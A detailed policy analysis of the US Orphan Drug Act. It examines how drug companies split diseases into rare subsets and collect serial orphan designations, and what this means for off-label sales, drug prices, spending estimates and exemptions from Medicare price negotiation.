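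The FDA's designations follow a similar pattern. By June 2003, the agency had granted 496 designations for subsets of diseases on the list, of which 210 (42%) were for subsets of rare diseases. Companies did not need to split rare diseases to get the rewards, so much of this splitting was probably real targeting. If researchers were finding useful subsets of rare diseases, they were presumably finding them in common diseases too.

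The timing of trials gives some reason to suspect that the common-disease subsets are artificial. New trials for them rose from two in 1983 to seven in 1984 and 21 in 1989, while trials for subsets of rare diseases stayed at four a year or fewer until 1990. Yin argues that finding real subtypes takes years, which would explain the delay for rare diseases. Companies can divide a disease artificially as soon as they have a reason to. But common diseases attract more research, so scientists may have identified their subtypes earlier.

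#### Larger markets

Among common diseases, companies split the smaller ones more. After the Orphan Drug Act, trials in disease subsets grew 462% more for diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients than for larger ones. The share of trials devoted to subsets rose sharply around the 200,000-patient threshold and declined steadily beyond 500,000.

Yin set the cutoff at 500,000 after seeing where the curve turned. Doing so tends to exaggerate the difference between the groups, and the comparison used only 36 diseases.

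A seminar participant suggested to Yin that the decline could occur even if no company were gaming the rules. A natural subtype that makes up 20% of a disease's patients qualifies as rare only if the whole disease has fewer than a million patients, so larger diseases would have fewer qualifying subtypes. Yin replies that small subtypes should also be easier to find in larger diseases, which would raise the share. It is hard to know which effect is stronger without data on the subtypes themselves.

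#### Sales and novelty

Yin also used a 2002 national survey of doctor visits to check how often doctors prescribed 240 approved orphan drugs. Drugs approved for subsets of common diseases had 3.19 times as many prescriptions as drugs for traditional rare diseases, after adjusting for the number of patients in the approved group. The extra prescriptions could be off-label sales, which companies that split diseases artificially would need. But the survey often lacked the detail to separate approved uses from off-label ones, and it recorded no prescriptions for 142 of the drugs. Doctors may also have found wider uses that the companies did not foresee.

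The subset drugs were also 33 percentage points less likely than drugs for traditional rare diseases to be new molecules, and 22 points less likely to get priority review, which the FDA gives to drugs that may be much better than existing treatments. A modified version of an old drug can still be well targeted, so the shortage of new molecules is weak evidence of relabelling. The difference in priority reviews is stronger evidence, because a drug that helped patients with no good alternative should often have qualified.

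### Where the 25% comes from

Yin multiplied each percentage increase by the number of trials before the change, the number of diseases and the number of years, and estimated that the Act led to about 269 new trials in total.

| Type of trial | Trials | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Long-recognized rare diseases | 154 | 57% |
| Subsets of diseases that were already rare | 48 | 18% |
| Artificial subsets, new projects | 39 | 14% |
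| Artificial subsets, relabelled projects | 28 | 10% |

Together, the two artificial categories make up about 67 trials, or 25% of the trials that Yin attributes to the Act. Yin also applied this percentage to the 240 orphan drugs on the market, which would mean that 60 of them resulted from artificial splitting. This assumes that artificial and genuine projects were equally likely to reach approval.

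Yin did not check whether the drug in each of the 67 trials would have worked in other patients. He counted as artificial all of the extra subset trials for diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients and all of the increase for the six diseases that crossed the threshold. If some of those subsets were medically sound, the 25% estimate is too high. The estimate also leaves out any artificial splitting of diseases with more than 500,000 patients, which would make it too low.

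The relabelling estimate is weaker. All 28 relabelled trials come from the six diseases that crossed the threshold. Yin estimated that these diseases gained 28 subset trials and lost 30 whole-disease trials. The smaller number is the most that could have moved from one category to the other, but Yin took it as the amount of relabelling. Some whole-disease trials probably stopped because they were no longer profitable without the credit. Yin argues this elsewhere in the paper, citing the same fall in trials as evidence that the credit encouraged research.

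The estimated loss of 30 trials also appears to contain an arithmetic error. The six diseases averaged 3.2 new trials a year each, so a 28% fall over four years is about 22 trials. Using 22 would lower the relabelling share from 10% to about 8%.

The data do not support Yin's claim that 10% is a lower bound for the total, because the estimate for the six diseases is a maximum. Yin calls it a lower bound because the method found no relabelling among the other common diseases but was biased against finding any, so there may well have been some. Yin published the work on splitting in 2009 as *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine*, and economists who cite that article give the figure as up to 10%, which is the safer reading.

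### Whether the estimate still applies

The trials in the study began more than 30 years ago, under the FDA's older, vaguer rule on subsets. If the agency enforces its 2013 rule well, the rule should block some of the splitting that companies could once get away with.

Congress has also halved the tax credit, which makes splitting less attractive if nothing else changes. In the invented example, this cut alone reverses the company's decision in the first row. But other parts of the rule have changed too. More expensive trials bring a larger credit, and some orphan drugs are exempt from Medicare price negotiation, which can make orphan status more valuable. Exclusivity may add little in very small markets because, as Bagley and colleagues point out, generic manufacturers often stay out of them anyway.

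High prices raise the profit a company could earn from patients outside the label, but they can also make off-label sales harder. Bagley and colleagues note that insurers may resist paying for expensive drugs without good trial evidence, and that they require advance approval for some drugs. A company that expects such refusals has more reason to seek a broad label.

The growth of biomarkers is probably the biggest problem with applying the 25% figure today. Few drugs in the early 1990s targeted a genetic mutation, so narrow subsets were often based on severity, stage or response to earlier treatment. Many subsets now have a biological basis that researchers can test. Trials for such subsets would increase as the science improved, even if companies never split a disease artificially. Anyone repeating Yin's count with current data would have to separate drugs that work only in patients with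 the biomarker from those that also work in patients without it.

Bagley and colleagues object similarly to all the evidence from the Act's early years. They argue that prices and technology have changed so much that comparisons from before and after 1983 show little about what the incentives do now. Yin's study is therefore better evidence that companies respond to the threshold than of how much they respond today.

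Matheny (2013), in *The economics of pharmaceutical development*, later compared prescriptions for diseases on either side of the 200,000-patient threshold. These diseases should be similar apart from their eligibility for orphan status, so a jump in prescriptions at the threshold would suggest that the Act had made drugs more available. Matheny found no significant jump and suggests that the incentives may have raised prices, which could reduce prescriptions even if companies developed more drugs.

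This finding does not directly contradict Yin, who counted new trials. It may also reflect poor data, since published estimates of a disease's prevalence can differ by a factor of two and place the disease on the wrong side of the 200,000-patient threshold. For that reason, Yin compared broad groups of diseases instead of looking for a jump at exactly 200,000. Splitting could also hide a jump, because a company with a drug for a disease just above the threshold can get the same incentives by seeking approval for a subset of patients.

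## Collecting several orphan designations for one widely sold drug

A company whose drug works in several unrelated rare diseases can request an orphan designation for each one, without dividing a common disease into rare subsets. The FDA counts the patients for each designation separately and leaves out anyone who takes the drug for a common disease.

### Counting patients disease by disease

The FDA explained in its 2013 rule that it counts patients separately for each disease. A drug for ovarian cancer, multiple myeloma and Kaposi's sarcoma, for example, could receive three designations even if the three cancers together affected more than 200,000 people. If each had 90,000 patients, the company could claim the Act's rewards on a drug with 270,000 potential patients. A drug for a single disease with 270,000 patients would not qualify on patient numbers unless the company could justify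 an orphan subset.

Companies can collect several orphan designations for one drug because the Act defines a rare disease but does not limit how many diseases a drug may treat. Companies had wanted the FDA to confirm this, and Gaffney (2013), in *FDA Finalizes Changes to Orphan Drug Regulation*, called the agency's answer a "much-desired clarification".

In the same rule, the FDA warned that companies might "game" approvals by seeking one narrow use after another when the overall use was common. But its safeguard, the subset test, applies only when the disease itself has 200,000 patients or more, so a company that moves from one rare disease to the next never faces it.

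Most drugs with several orphan uses would still qualify if the FDA added up the patients across those uses. *Modifying the Criteria for Granting Orphan Drug Market Exclusivity*, by Socal, Parasrampuria and Anderson, examined 86 drugs that had won at least two orphan approvals by July 2017. Under a combined limit of 200,000 patients, 21 of them, about a quarter, would have lost some of their exclusivity.

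A company can also collect several periods of exclusivity from one designation. If the FDA approves a drug for some patients with the designated disease and later for others, each approval starts a seven-year period for the newly approved use. A 2017 post on the FDA Law Blog, *Orphan Drugs*, lists many examples. The cancer drug Velcade received a designation for multiple myeloma in January 2003. That May, the FDA approved it for patients who had already tried at least two other treatments. In 2005, the FDA extended the approval to patients who had tried one treatment, and in 2008 to patients who had not yet been treated. The last exclusivity period ended in June 2015, 12 years after the first began.

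### Which approval comes first

The FDA first approved Humira, for many years the world's best-selling medicine, in late 2002 for rheumatoid arthritis, a common disease that affects more than a million Americans. In 2005 its maker requested an orphan designation for juvenile rheumatoid arthritis, telling the FDA that the disease affected 30,000 to 50,000 Americans, according to KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Manipulate Orphan Drug Rules To Create Prized Monopolies* (2017). The FDA approved that use in 2008 for children aged 4 and over, and in 2014 for those aged 2 to 4. It also approved Humira for other rare conditions, including uveitis, an inflammation of the eye.

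Tim Coté, who ran the FDA's orphan drug office before founding a consulting firm, recommends this route to companies. Earlier trials have shown that the drug is safe, so a company can start testing it in the rare disease without much preparatory work.

By contrast, the FDA first approved rituximab (Rituxan) for a rare form of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, in 1997, and later for rheumatoid arthritis, a more common disease, in 2006. *Johns Hopkins Researchers Call for Orphan Drug Reform* (Mezher, 2015) describes the researchers' critique of the Act, which cites rituximab as an example of a company winning approval for a narrow use and then broadening it. The FDA likewise approved the alertness drug modafinil (Provigil) for narcolepsy in December 1998 and for two common problems, sleep apnea and shift-work sleep disorder, in January 2004.

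A company that expects a drug to work in a common disease may have good reason to start with a rare one, because it can start selling sooner and run the larger trials later. KFF Health News cites a finding that about two-thirds of orphan drugs won approval with one adequate, well-controlled trial plus supporting evidence, whereas the FDA typically wants two or three such trials for a mass-market drug.

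The timing of later approvals suggests that some companies plan from the start to expand from a rare disease to a common one. *Cost of Exempting Sole Orphan Drugs From Medicare Negotiation* (Vogel, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) identified 13 drugs with high Medicare spending that were first approved for a rare disease and later for a common one. Ten of them added the common disease within four years. Trials in a common disease and the FDA's review usually take years, so several of these companies were probably already working on the common use when they won approval for the rare one. They may have chosen that order to collect orphan rewards, but companies also often test a new drug first in patients who have few other options, because those patients have the most to gain from a risky treatment.

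Gleevec has several rare uses and no common one. The FDA approved it in May 2001 for chronic myeloid leukemia, which had about 42,000 patients, and in February 2002 for a digestive tract tumor with about 15,000. By 2017 it had nine orphan approvals. Martin Makary, a Johns Hopkins doctor who later became FDA commissioner, argued in 2015 that Gleevec was never meant for an orphan population and that its maker had looked for small groups of patients to win more approvals. But the first two diseases it was approved for are separate cancers, with about 57,000 patients combined. If Gleevec is an abuse of the Act, the reason is how much money the drug made, which patient counts don't measure.

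### What each exclusivity blocks

In 2016, AstraZeneca tested the limits of exclusivity with Crestor, a cholesterol drug the FDA had first approved in 2003. Crestor brought in more than a fifth of the company's $23.6 billion in sales in 2015, and its protection from generic copies was due to end on July 8, 2016. On May 27, the FDA approved it for children aged 7 to 17 with a severe inherited form of high cholesterol. According to *Judge refuses to block generic versions of AstraZeneca's Crestor* (Pierson, 2016), the disease affects about one person in a million, which would be roughly 300 Americans of all ages.

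The approval gave AstraZeneca exclusivity for that use until May 2023. The company then sued to keep new generics off the market for every use until that date. Karst (2016) describes the company's argument in *AstraZeneca, iPR Launch Preemptive Lawsuit Against FDA Over Generic CRESTOR Approval*. AstraZeneca said that federal rules required a generic drug's label to include all the information about children on the original's label. It argued that the FDA could not approve the generics at all, because orphan exclusivity kept their labels from including the new use. It also argued that omitting this information would be unsafe.

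The FDA had rejected a similar argument about the antipsychotic Abilify in 2015, and a court had agreed with the agency. On July 19, 2016, a judge refused to block the Crestor generics. Pink Sheet's *Crestor Generics To Launch After 12-Day Delay* estimates that the delay brought AstraZeneca tens of millions of dollars. That made the lawsuit profitable, but seven more years without competition would have been worth far more.

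Generic companies got around the exclusivity with a carve-out, or "skinny label". They left the protected use off their labels and sold the drug for its other uses. Doctors can still prescribe the generic off-label for the protected use.

Carve-outs also limit what a company gains by winning one orphan approval after another. Sigma-Tau had some form of orphan exclusivity for Carnitor, a drug for a metabolic disorder, for more than 20 years. It won a second orphan approval four months before its first exclusivity expired, and a third one day before the second expired. The company attributed the timing to the length of clinical trials and changes in medical strategy. In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected Sigma-Tau's challenge to the FDA's approval of generics for a use that was no longer protected.

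Gleevec's generics arrived in a similar way. All but one of its orphan exclusivities had expired by 2015, so two generics could enter the market. The remaining exclusivity, which covered some newly diagnosed patients with a form of acute leukemia, lasted until 2020.

### When a cluster of protected uses keeps copies out

A carve-out works best when a generic company can delete a separate line from the label. The FDA Law Blog post describes a problem that arises when new wording replaces a drug's old indication. Suppose a label first covers cancer patients who have tried another treatment. The drug's maker then wins approval for newly diagnosed patients, and the label now says only that the drug treats the cancer. When exclusivity for the original group expires, a generic company cannot delete the newer use, because the label no longer lists it separately. It would have to add words that limit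 the drug to previously treated patients.

The post names Velcade, the leukemia drug Imbruvica and two others as possible examples. It suggests that the FDA allow such additions, which it calls "carve-ins", and that the officials who review brand-name labels consult the office that approves generics before settling the wording.

Even when a carve-out is possible, a generic company may gain little from it. The makers of generic Crestor lost only a few hundred potential patients. But if a drug treats four rare diseases and three are still protected, a generic company can advertise its version only for the fourth. It may wait for the other protections to expire, particularly if the drug is expensive to copy.

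Biosimilars, which are near-copies of drugs made from living cells (biologics), are especially expensive to develop. Stacie Dusetzina, a health policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, told Axios in *Blockbuster drugs are stacking up orphan approvals* (2019) that orphan approvals might discourage competitors from entering the market, since a hospital or insurer may prefer a product approved for every use. Six of the eight best-selling biologics in 2017 had orphan approvals, and three still had some orphan exclusivity in 2019.

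AbbVie, Humira's maker, replied that biosimilars would enter the market for Humira's common uses two years before its last orphan exclusivity expired. Scott Gottlieb, then FDA commissioner, accepted that orphan approvals might give established drugs a commercial advantage but said insurers were supposed to negotiate. Many patents also protected Humira, so it is hard to tell what orphan exclusivity added.

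Estimates of the cost vary widely. Padula, Parasrampuria and colleagues (2020) found in *Market Exclusivity for Drugs with Multiple Orphan Approvals (1983–2017) and Associated Budget* that drugs with five orphan approvals averaged 13.4 additional years of exclusivity. They estimated that the extra exclusivity could cost $591 billion over seven years, or about $84 billion a year.

That figure is hard to believe. *US Spending on High-Revenue Rare Disease Drugs in 2022* (Mooney, Kesselheim and Rome, 2025) put all US spending on prescription drugs in 2022 at $603 billion. Padula and colleagues multiplied the price of each drug by the number of people estimated to have the disease, including those who never took the drug. They also counted exclusivity as lasting until protection for the last protected use expired, although generics may be able to enter for other uses much earlier.

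Three of the same researchers reached a much lower figure in the study of 86 drugs. Socal and colleagues estimated that if the FDA had denied exclusivity to drugs above a combined 200,000 patients, Medicare could have saved about $2 billion in 2017 and private insurers $814 million. This estimate covers only the exclusivity that the limit would have removed, so the two figures are not quite comparable. But it is probably a better guide to the size of the problem, because the researchers started from what insurers had actually paid.

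### Counting the drugs

A KFF Health News investigation made serial designation a political issue in 2017. Its reporters searched FDA databases and found that more than 70 orphan drugs had first won approval for mass-market use, and more than 80 others for more than one rare disease. Together, these made up about a third of orphan approvals since the program began. The head of the FDA's orphan drug office said the agency would look into the findings.

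That October, Mike Lanthier, an FDA analyst, presented the agency's own count. *FDA Analyst Counters Critiques of Orphan Drug Act* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the FDA approved 451 orphan drugs between 1983 and 2016. Of these, 374 (83%) started with an orphan use and 12% with a common disease.

Despite the argument over them, the two counts roughly agree. Lanthier emphasized the 374 drugs, out of 451, that started with an orphan use alone. The remaining 77 are consistent with KFF Health News's figure of more than 70.

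Lanthier also checked whether companies used an orphan approval to enter the market before adding uses for common diseases. Three-quarters of the 374 drugs were never approved for anything else. Another 11% gained a use within the same disease, such as treatment of children, and 8% gained approval for another rare disease. Only 7%, or about 26 drugs, gained approval for a common disease.

About a fifth of orphan drugs have both rare and common uses, according to a study that the Congressional Research Service cites. *Orphan Drugs Represent a Small Share of US Prescription Drug Spending*, from the Center for Biosimilars, reports a similar share, 98 out of 449.

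By contrast, Lanthier found that eight of the 20 best-selling drugs of 2016 had at least one orphan use, and three of those eight had started with one. Among the 100 drugs with the highest US sales in 2022, Mooney and colleagues found 24 with both rare and common uses and 19 with only rare ones. Ten of those 19 had more than one orphan indication, like Gleevec.

### Off-label sales

A drug can reach a large market without a second approval. In *The Prevalence and Cost of Unapproved Uses of Top-Selling Orphan Drugs*, Kesselheim, Myers and colleagues (2012) studied four drugs that were among the 100 top sellers of 2009 and had started with an orphan use. They linked prescriptions to diagnoses for older, low-income patients in Pennsylvania and New Jersey from 1999 through 2005.

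| Drug | Approved rare use | Share of use for the rare disease | All other use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidoderm | Nerve pain after shingles | 17.7% | 82.3% |
| Provigil | Narcolepsy | 12.2% | 87.8% |
| Sensipar | High calcium caused by parathyroid cancer | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| Gleevec | Chronic myeloid leukemia and a digestive tract tumor | 61.3% | 38.7% |

Some of the other use was FDA-approved. The FDA approved Sensipar for a common complication of kidney disease in the same month that it approved the drug's rare use, and that complication accounted for 74.5% of prescriptions. It approved Provigil's two common uses in 2004. Lidoderm had no approved common use during the study. Its makers had qualified for orphan status with an estimate of 191,000 patients, just under the threshold.

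Kesselheim and colleagues suggest that doctors prescribed Lidoderm and Provigil widely because they treat pain and sleepiness, symptoms that many diseases share. Gleevec treats particular cancers, so doctors had less reason to try it for other diseases. Marketing may also have contributed. Provigil's maker paid $425 million in 2008 to settle allegations that it had promoted the drug for unapproved uses.

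Insurers can restrict off-label sales. In May 2004, Pennsylvania's program started requiring doctors to confirm that they were prescribing Lidoderm for its approved use, and off-label use in the program fell substantially. In New Jersey, which had no such requirement, it kept rising. A company that plans to make most of its money from off-label sales therefore risks losing insurers' payments.

The study of four top sellers does not show how often doctors prescribe a typical orphan drug off-label, because the researchers chose drugs with large sales, and a drug for a truly small market can reach large sales only through a high price or wider use. The patients also did not represent the whole country. Kesselheim and colleagues applied the same percentages to Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and estimated that it spent $495 million on off-label use of the four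 drugs. But most people on Medicaid are much younger than the patients in the study and may have taken the drugs for different reasons.

### Counting the dollars

In a 2021 *Health Affairs* article, Chua, Kimmel and Conti used insurance claims for 12.8 million privately insured people under 65 to measure spending on rare and common uses of 15 top-selling partial orphan drugs. The University of Michigan's *Most dollars spent on top-selling “orphan drugs” don’t go to treat people* reports that 21% of the money spent on these drugs in 2018 went to treat rare diseases and more than 70% to treat common ones. For Neulasta, a drug given to chemotherapy patients, the rare use accounted for 0.6% of spending.

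The share of spending that went to rare diseases differed greatly depending on which approval came first. Seven of the drugs, including Humira, were first approved for a common disease, and only about one-twelfth of spending on them was for rare diseases. For the eight first approved for a rare disease, about 40% of spending was for common diseases. Chua finds this 40% more worrying because a company may have won approval with the smaller trials that the FDA accepts for rare diseases, set a high price, and kept that price when the drug reached the larger market.

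Vogel and colleagues have newer and broader figures, but only for Medicare. They identified 95 drugs that had at least one orphan use and cost Medicare more than $200 million in some year between 2012 and 2021.

| Approved uses | Drugs | Medicare spending, 2012–2021 | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare disease | 25 | $77 billion | 15% |
| Several rare diseases, none common | 20 | $108 billion | 21% |
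| Rare disease first, common disease later | 13 | $75 billion | 15% |
| Common disease first, rare disease later | 37 | $257 billion | 50% |

Drugs used for both rare and common diseases make up about a fifth of all orphan drugs, but 50 of the 95 in this sample and 64% of the spending. Vogel and colleagues did not separate each drug's spending by disease, so the $332 billion includes a large share spent on common uses.

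### Why critics and defenders disagree

Defenders of the Act usually count drugs. By that measure, the Act mostly supports medicines for rare diseases, since most orphan drugs in Lanthier's figures start with a rare disease and never go beyond it.

Defenders often count only what patients with rare diseases spend. KFF Health News' *Study Says Concerns About Orphan Drug Spending Are Unjustified* describes a study that did this. AHIP, the health insurers' trade group, objected that the study left out the sales that most worried insurers. According to the Center for Biosimilars, AHIP calculated that more than 93% of prescriptions for Remicade, an arthritis and bowel disease drug, were for uses without orphan status. Excluding those prescriptions can make Remicade look like a small expense.

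Including drugs that started with a common disease overstates the subsidy from the Orphan Drug Act. Most of the money spent on Humira, for example, is not a reward from the Act. The tax credit depends on what the company spends on trials in the rare disease, and exclusivity covers only the rare use. Humira would have earned billions from rheumatoid arthritis without the Act. The $257 billion that Medicare spent on drugs that started with a common disease therefore reflects how well those drugs sold and is a very poor measure of what the subsidy cost.

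Critics find the rewards hard to justify when a drug's large sales show that its maker could afford another trial, although the maker may still have no reason to run one. Peter Saltonstall, who led the National Organization for Rare Disorders, said that Humira was "not a true orphan drug", but added that the law allowed its maker to seek the designation.

### What follow-on trials are worth to patients

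New uses of drugs already on the market rose from 19% of US orphan approvals in the 1980s to 47% in the 2010s, according to *Investigating the landscape of US orphan product approvals* (Miller and Lanthier, 2018), which classified 667 orphan approvals from 1983 through 2017. Cancer drugs were a major reason for the increase. Opdivo, for example, was approved for melanoma in 2014 and for Hodgkin lymphoma in 2016.

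Miller and Lanthier, who both worked at the FDA, argue that these approvals help patients who might otherwise take a drug off-label without knowing whether it works for them. A trial can establish the right dose, show how children respond and reveal side effects particular to the disease. Insurers also pay more readily for an approved use.

The argument is strongest for drugs that doctors already prescribe off-label. Suppose 10,000 people have a rare disease, and 6,000 of them take a drug that the FDA has approved only for a common one. A trial in the rare disease would cost $40 million. If it succeeded, another 1,000 patients would start taking the drug, each bringing in $5,000 of profit a year for seven years, or $35 million in total. The company would therefore lose $5 million even if it were certain of success. A 25% tax credit would return $10 million and make the trial worthwhile.

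The company in this invented example may already earn billions from the drug, but the trial would not happen without the subsidy. The trial would mainly benefit the 6,000 people already taking the drug, who would find out whether it helps them. A negative result would also be useful to them, but it would reduce the company's sales.

Now suppose that only 1,000 patients take the drug off-label because insurers refuse to pay for the rest, and that approval would add 4,000. The extra profit would be $140 million, and the company should run the trial without help. It would still receive the $10 million, because the FDA grants designations without asking how many patients already take the drug.

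When a drug is close to losing its patents, exclusivity is less useful than the tax credit for encouraging such trials, because doctors can prescribe generics sold for the common disease to treat the rare one too. Crestor's maker could expect to earn little from a few hundred new patients, so blocking generics for everyone else would have been by far the most valuable result of the approval. Whatever the company's motive, children with the disease gained a treatment that the FDA had reviewed for them.

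Chua welcomes research into rare uses of established drugs. But this research costs less than developing a new drug, so Chua doubts that companies should get the same rewards for it as for a drug that would not otherwise exist. Gottlieb likewise suggested in 2019 that a drug already on the market might not need as much incentive.

How much less they need depends on how many of these trials produce something valuable. Miller and Lanthier found that about two-thirds of orphan approvals received priority review in each decade since that program began, even as new uses of old drugs became more common. That share would probably have fallen if most of the new uses were trivial. But the figure covers all orphan approvals, and Miller and Lanthier acknowledge that they cannot tell which new uses are real innovations and which only extend an existing product line.

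## Orphan status, high prices and exemption from Medicare negotiation

The Orphan Drug Act can raise a drug's price only by keeping competitors off the market, and patents usually do that already. Many critics nonetheless blame the Act for the high prices of orphan drugs. Orphan status also affects prices through exemptions that Congress has added to other laws since 2010, including the law that lets Medicare negotiate what it pays for drugs.

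### What orphan drugs cost

In 2015, the median orphan drug in the United States cost nearly $100,000 per patient per year, almost 20 times the median for other drugs, according to a market report that Bagley and colleagues cite. In 2023, Medicare and its patients together spent $138,200 per person on Jakafi, a blood cancer drug, according to *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* (2025), a brief from the health policy research group KFF. They spent $76,100 per person on Keytruda and $69,800 on Opdivo, two cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumors.

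The twentyfold gap is a poor measure of how orphan status affects prices, because it compares drugs for cancer and severe genetic diseases with a group that includes cheap pills for everyday conditions. Drugs for common cancers cost about as much as many orphan drugs. In 2025, a 30-day supply of Kisqali or Verzenio, both for breast cancer, cost Medicare a little over $15,000 before rebates, according to *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program*, a list of negotiated prices from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. Jakafi, an orphan drug, cost $16,700 per prescription in 2023. Among the cancer drugs that Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe compared, the typical orphan drug cost only 14% to 47% more per month than the typical drug without orphan designation.

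Orphan drugs have also taken a growing share of spending. Using pharmacy claims from one large health insurer's private plans, Bagley and colleagues found that orphan drugs accounted for 7.3% of spending on brand-name drugs in 1995–2005 and 20.6% in 2006–2016.

| Growth from 1995–2005 to 2006–2016 | Orphan drugs | Other brand-name drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in use in a typical year | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
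| Patients per drug | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Spending per patient | 3.3 times | 1.9 times |
| Total spending | 8.7 times | 2.6 times |

The larger number of orphan drugs and the faster growth in spending per patient contributed about equally to the rising share. Higher prices therefore explain at most about half of the rise, even if they caused all the growth in spending per patient.

The 20.6% includes spending on common diseases, because Bagley and colleagues counted a drug as an orphan drug in every year if it had won any orphan approval by the end of 2017. All of Humira's sales count, including those for rheumatoid arthritis in the years before its first orphan approval. The claims also leave out rebates and most drugs that patients receive in hospitals and clinics.

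### Why insurers pay

Many rare diseases have only one treatment, so an insurer cannot steer patients to a cheaper alternative. Bagley and colleagues add that patient groups are well organized, which makes refusing coverage politically difficult.

Small numbers of patients also help the seller. A drug that costs $300,000 a year and treats 1,000 Americans adds less than a dollar per person to national health spending, so an insurer saves little by contesting its price. A small firm with one orphan drug also has less to lose than a large company with many common drugs, which may hold back on price for fear that Congress will regulate everything it sells. Demand grew further after the Affordable Care Act of 2010 abolished annual and lifetime limits on what insurance pays.

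Expected prices also determine which drugs get developed. A company will develop a drug for 2,000 patients only if it expects to charge a high price per patient. Drugs that could not be sold at such prices never reach the market, so they don't lower the average. Drugs for rare diseases would therefore be expensive on average even if Congress had never created orphan status.

### Few rivals, with or without exclusivity

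Prices can stay high long after legal protection ends. A company has to pay to develop and manufacture a copy of a drug, and it may never earn that money back from a few thousand patients. The original maker can also cut its price as soon as a rival appears. A rival that expects this may stay away, in which case the price never falls. The problem is worse for biologics because copies of them are especially expensive to develop and manufacture.

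Evidence from generic drugs in general supports this account. Bagley and colleagues cite a study in which a fall from three manufacturers to two was associated with price increases of up to 37%. They also cite a government report on generics whose prices had risen by more than 1,000%. The markets for those drugs made up only 0.03% of generic prescriptions.

Orphan exclusivity raises a drug's price only while nothing else blocks competition and another company wants to sell a copy. It outlasted every patent for half of the orphan drugs approved in 1985–1994 but for only 18% of those approved in 2005–2014.

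Because some patents are weak, exclusivity probably matters in more than 18% of cases. But exclusivity outlasted patents less and less often as orphan prices rose, so it is unlikely to explain most of the increase. The tax credit is an even less likely cause, because it does not change what insurers will pay.

### Old drugs at new prices

Exclusivity matters most for drugs whose patents have expired or never existed. A company can show that an old, cheap medicine works in a rare condition and win exclusivity for that use.

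Makena is a well-known example. Its active ingredient is a hormone that the FDA first approved in 1956. In 2003, a trial funded by the National Institutes of Health suggested that weekly injections prevented some premature births among women who had already had one. No company was then selling an approved version for this purpose, so pharmacies mixed the drug to order, a practice called compounding, for about $10 to $20 an injection. In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena with orphan exclusivity. Its seller, KV Pharmaceutical, had neither discovered the drug nor paid for the trial that led doctors to prescribe it, but set a price of $1,500 an injection. A woman might need 20 injections during a pregnancy, which would have cost $30,000, up from $400 at most for the compounded drug.

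Exclusivity limits what the FDA may approve but does not directly stop pharmacies from compounding a drug. KV was counting on the FDA to act against the pharmacies that did. After protests from doctors and members of Congress, the agency announced in March 2011 that it did not intend to take action, and KV cut the price to $690 within days.

Makena's approval benefited patients by giving them a drug from a manufacturer that the FDA inspected and by requiring a second trial. That trial found no benefit from the drug, and the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023, but insurers paid high prices for it in the meantime. Firdapse drew similar complaints because some patients had been getting its active ingredient free.

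### How later laws reused orphan status

The Affordable Care Act created an annual fee for companies that sell brand-name drugs to government programs. Sales of orphan drugs do not count toward the fee, but a drug loses this exemption once the FDA approves it for a common disease.

The same law brought more hospitals, including small rural ones and some cancer centers, into 340B, a program of mandatory drug discounts. Companies do not have to give these hospitals the discount on orphan drugs. The Department of Health and Human Services tried to limit this exemption to prescriptions for the designated rare disease, but the drug industry's trade group sued, and a federal court ruled against the department in 2014 and again in 2015. A rural hospital can therefore lose the discount on a drug with an orphan designation even when it prescribes the drug for a common disease.

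Exemption from Medicare negotiation is worth much more to companies than either of these. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 requires CMS to negotiate the prices of some Medicare drugs. Small-molecule drugs, which are mostly pills, become eligible seven years after approval, and biologics after 11 years, if no company is selling a generic or biosimilar version. CMS ranks the eligible drugs by Medicare spending and selects from the top. The new price takes effect almost two years after selection, so people often describe the waits as nine and 13 years.

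Congress has always excluded some orphan drugs from Medicare negotiation, and it widened the exclusion in July 2025 through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and budget law. The table compares the original and current rules.

| Benefit | Which drugs qualify | What happens when the FDA approves a common use |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from industry fee (2010) | Drugs for which a company received the orphan tax credit | The exemption ends |
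| Exemption from some hospital discounts (2010) | Any drug with an orphan designation | The exemption continues |
| Exclusion from Medicare negotiation (2022) | Drugs designated for one rare disease and approved only for that disease | The exclusion ends, and the wait counts from the drug's first approval |
| Exclusion from Medicare negotiation (2025) | Drugs approved only for rare diseases for which they have designations, however many | The exclusion ends, and the wait starts from the approval of the common use |

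Under the 2022 rule, a drug could lose its exemption from Medicare negotiation because of a second orphan designation alone, before its maker had tested it in the second disease. The 2025 rule also exempts drugs with several orphan uses and no use for a common disease. Judging by Vogel and colleagues' Medicare figures, it more than doubled the spending that falls in the categories Congress protects, though some of these drugs have since lost their patents.

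CMS's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program and Medicare Prescription Drug Benefit Program* (2026) proposes permanent rules for the negotiation program, including how the agency would apply the exclusion. CMS would consider every form and strength of a drug that one company sells, so the company could not protect the rare use by selling the drug for that use under a separate brand name. But CMS would consider only FDA-approved uses, so a drug that doctors prescribe mostly off-label for common diseases would still qualify.

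### Keytruda's 13 months

The FDA first approved Keytruda in September 2014 as an orphan drug for melanoma. In October 2015, it approved Keytruda for the most common type of lung cancer, which was not an orphan use.

Keytruda is a biologic, so it has to wait 11 years before CMS can select it for price negotiation. Under the 2022 law, the wait started with the melanoma approval and ended in September 2025, in time for the list of selected drugs that CMS had to publish by February 1, 2026. A negotiated price would have taken effect in 2028. The 2025 law excludes the 13 months when Keytruda was only an orphan drug, so the wait started with the lung cancer approval and ended in October 2026. CMS can therefore first select Keytruda for the list due by February 1, 2027, and a negotiated price would take effect in 2029.

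Because CMS selects drugs once a year, a much shorter orphan period can have the same effect. Opdivo was solely an orphan drug from December 2014 to March 2015. Those three months moved the end of its waiting period from December 2025 to March 2026, just after the 2026 selection deadline, and delayed Medicare negotiation by a full year.

| Drug | First approval, for a rare disease | First approval for a common disease | First possible selection, 2022 law | First possible selection, 2025 law |
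|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keytruda | September 2014 | October 2015 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Opdivo | December 2014 | March 2015 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Yervoy | March 2011 | April 2018 | 2026 | 2030 |
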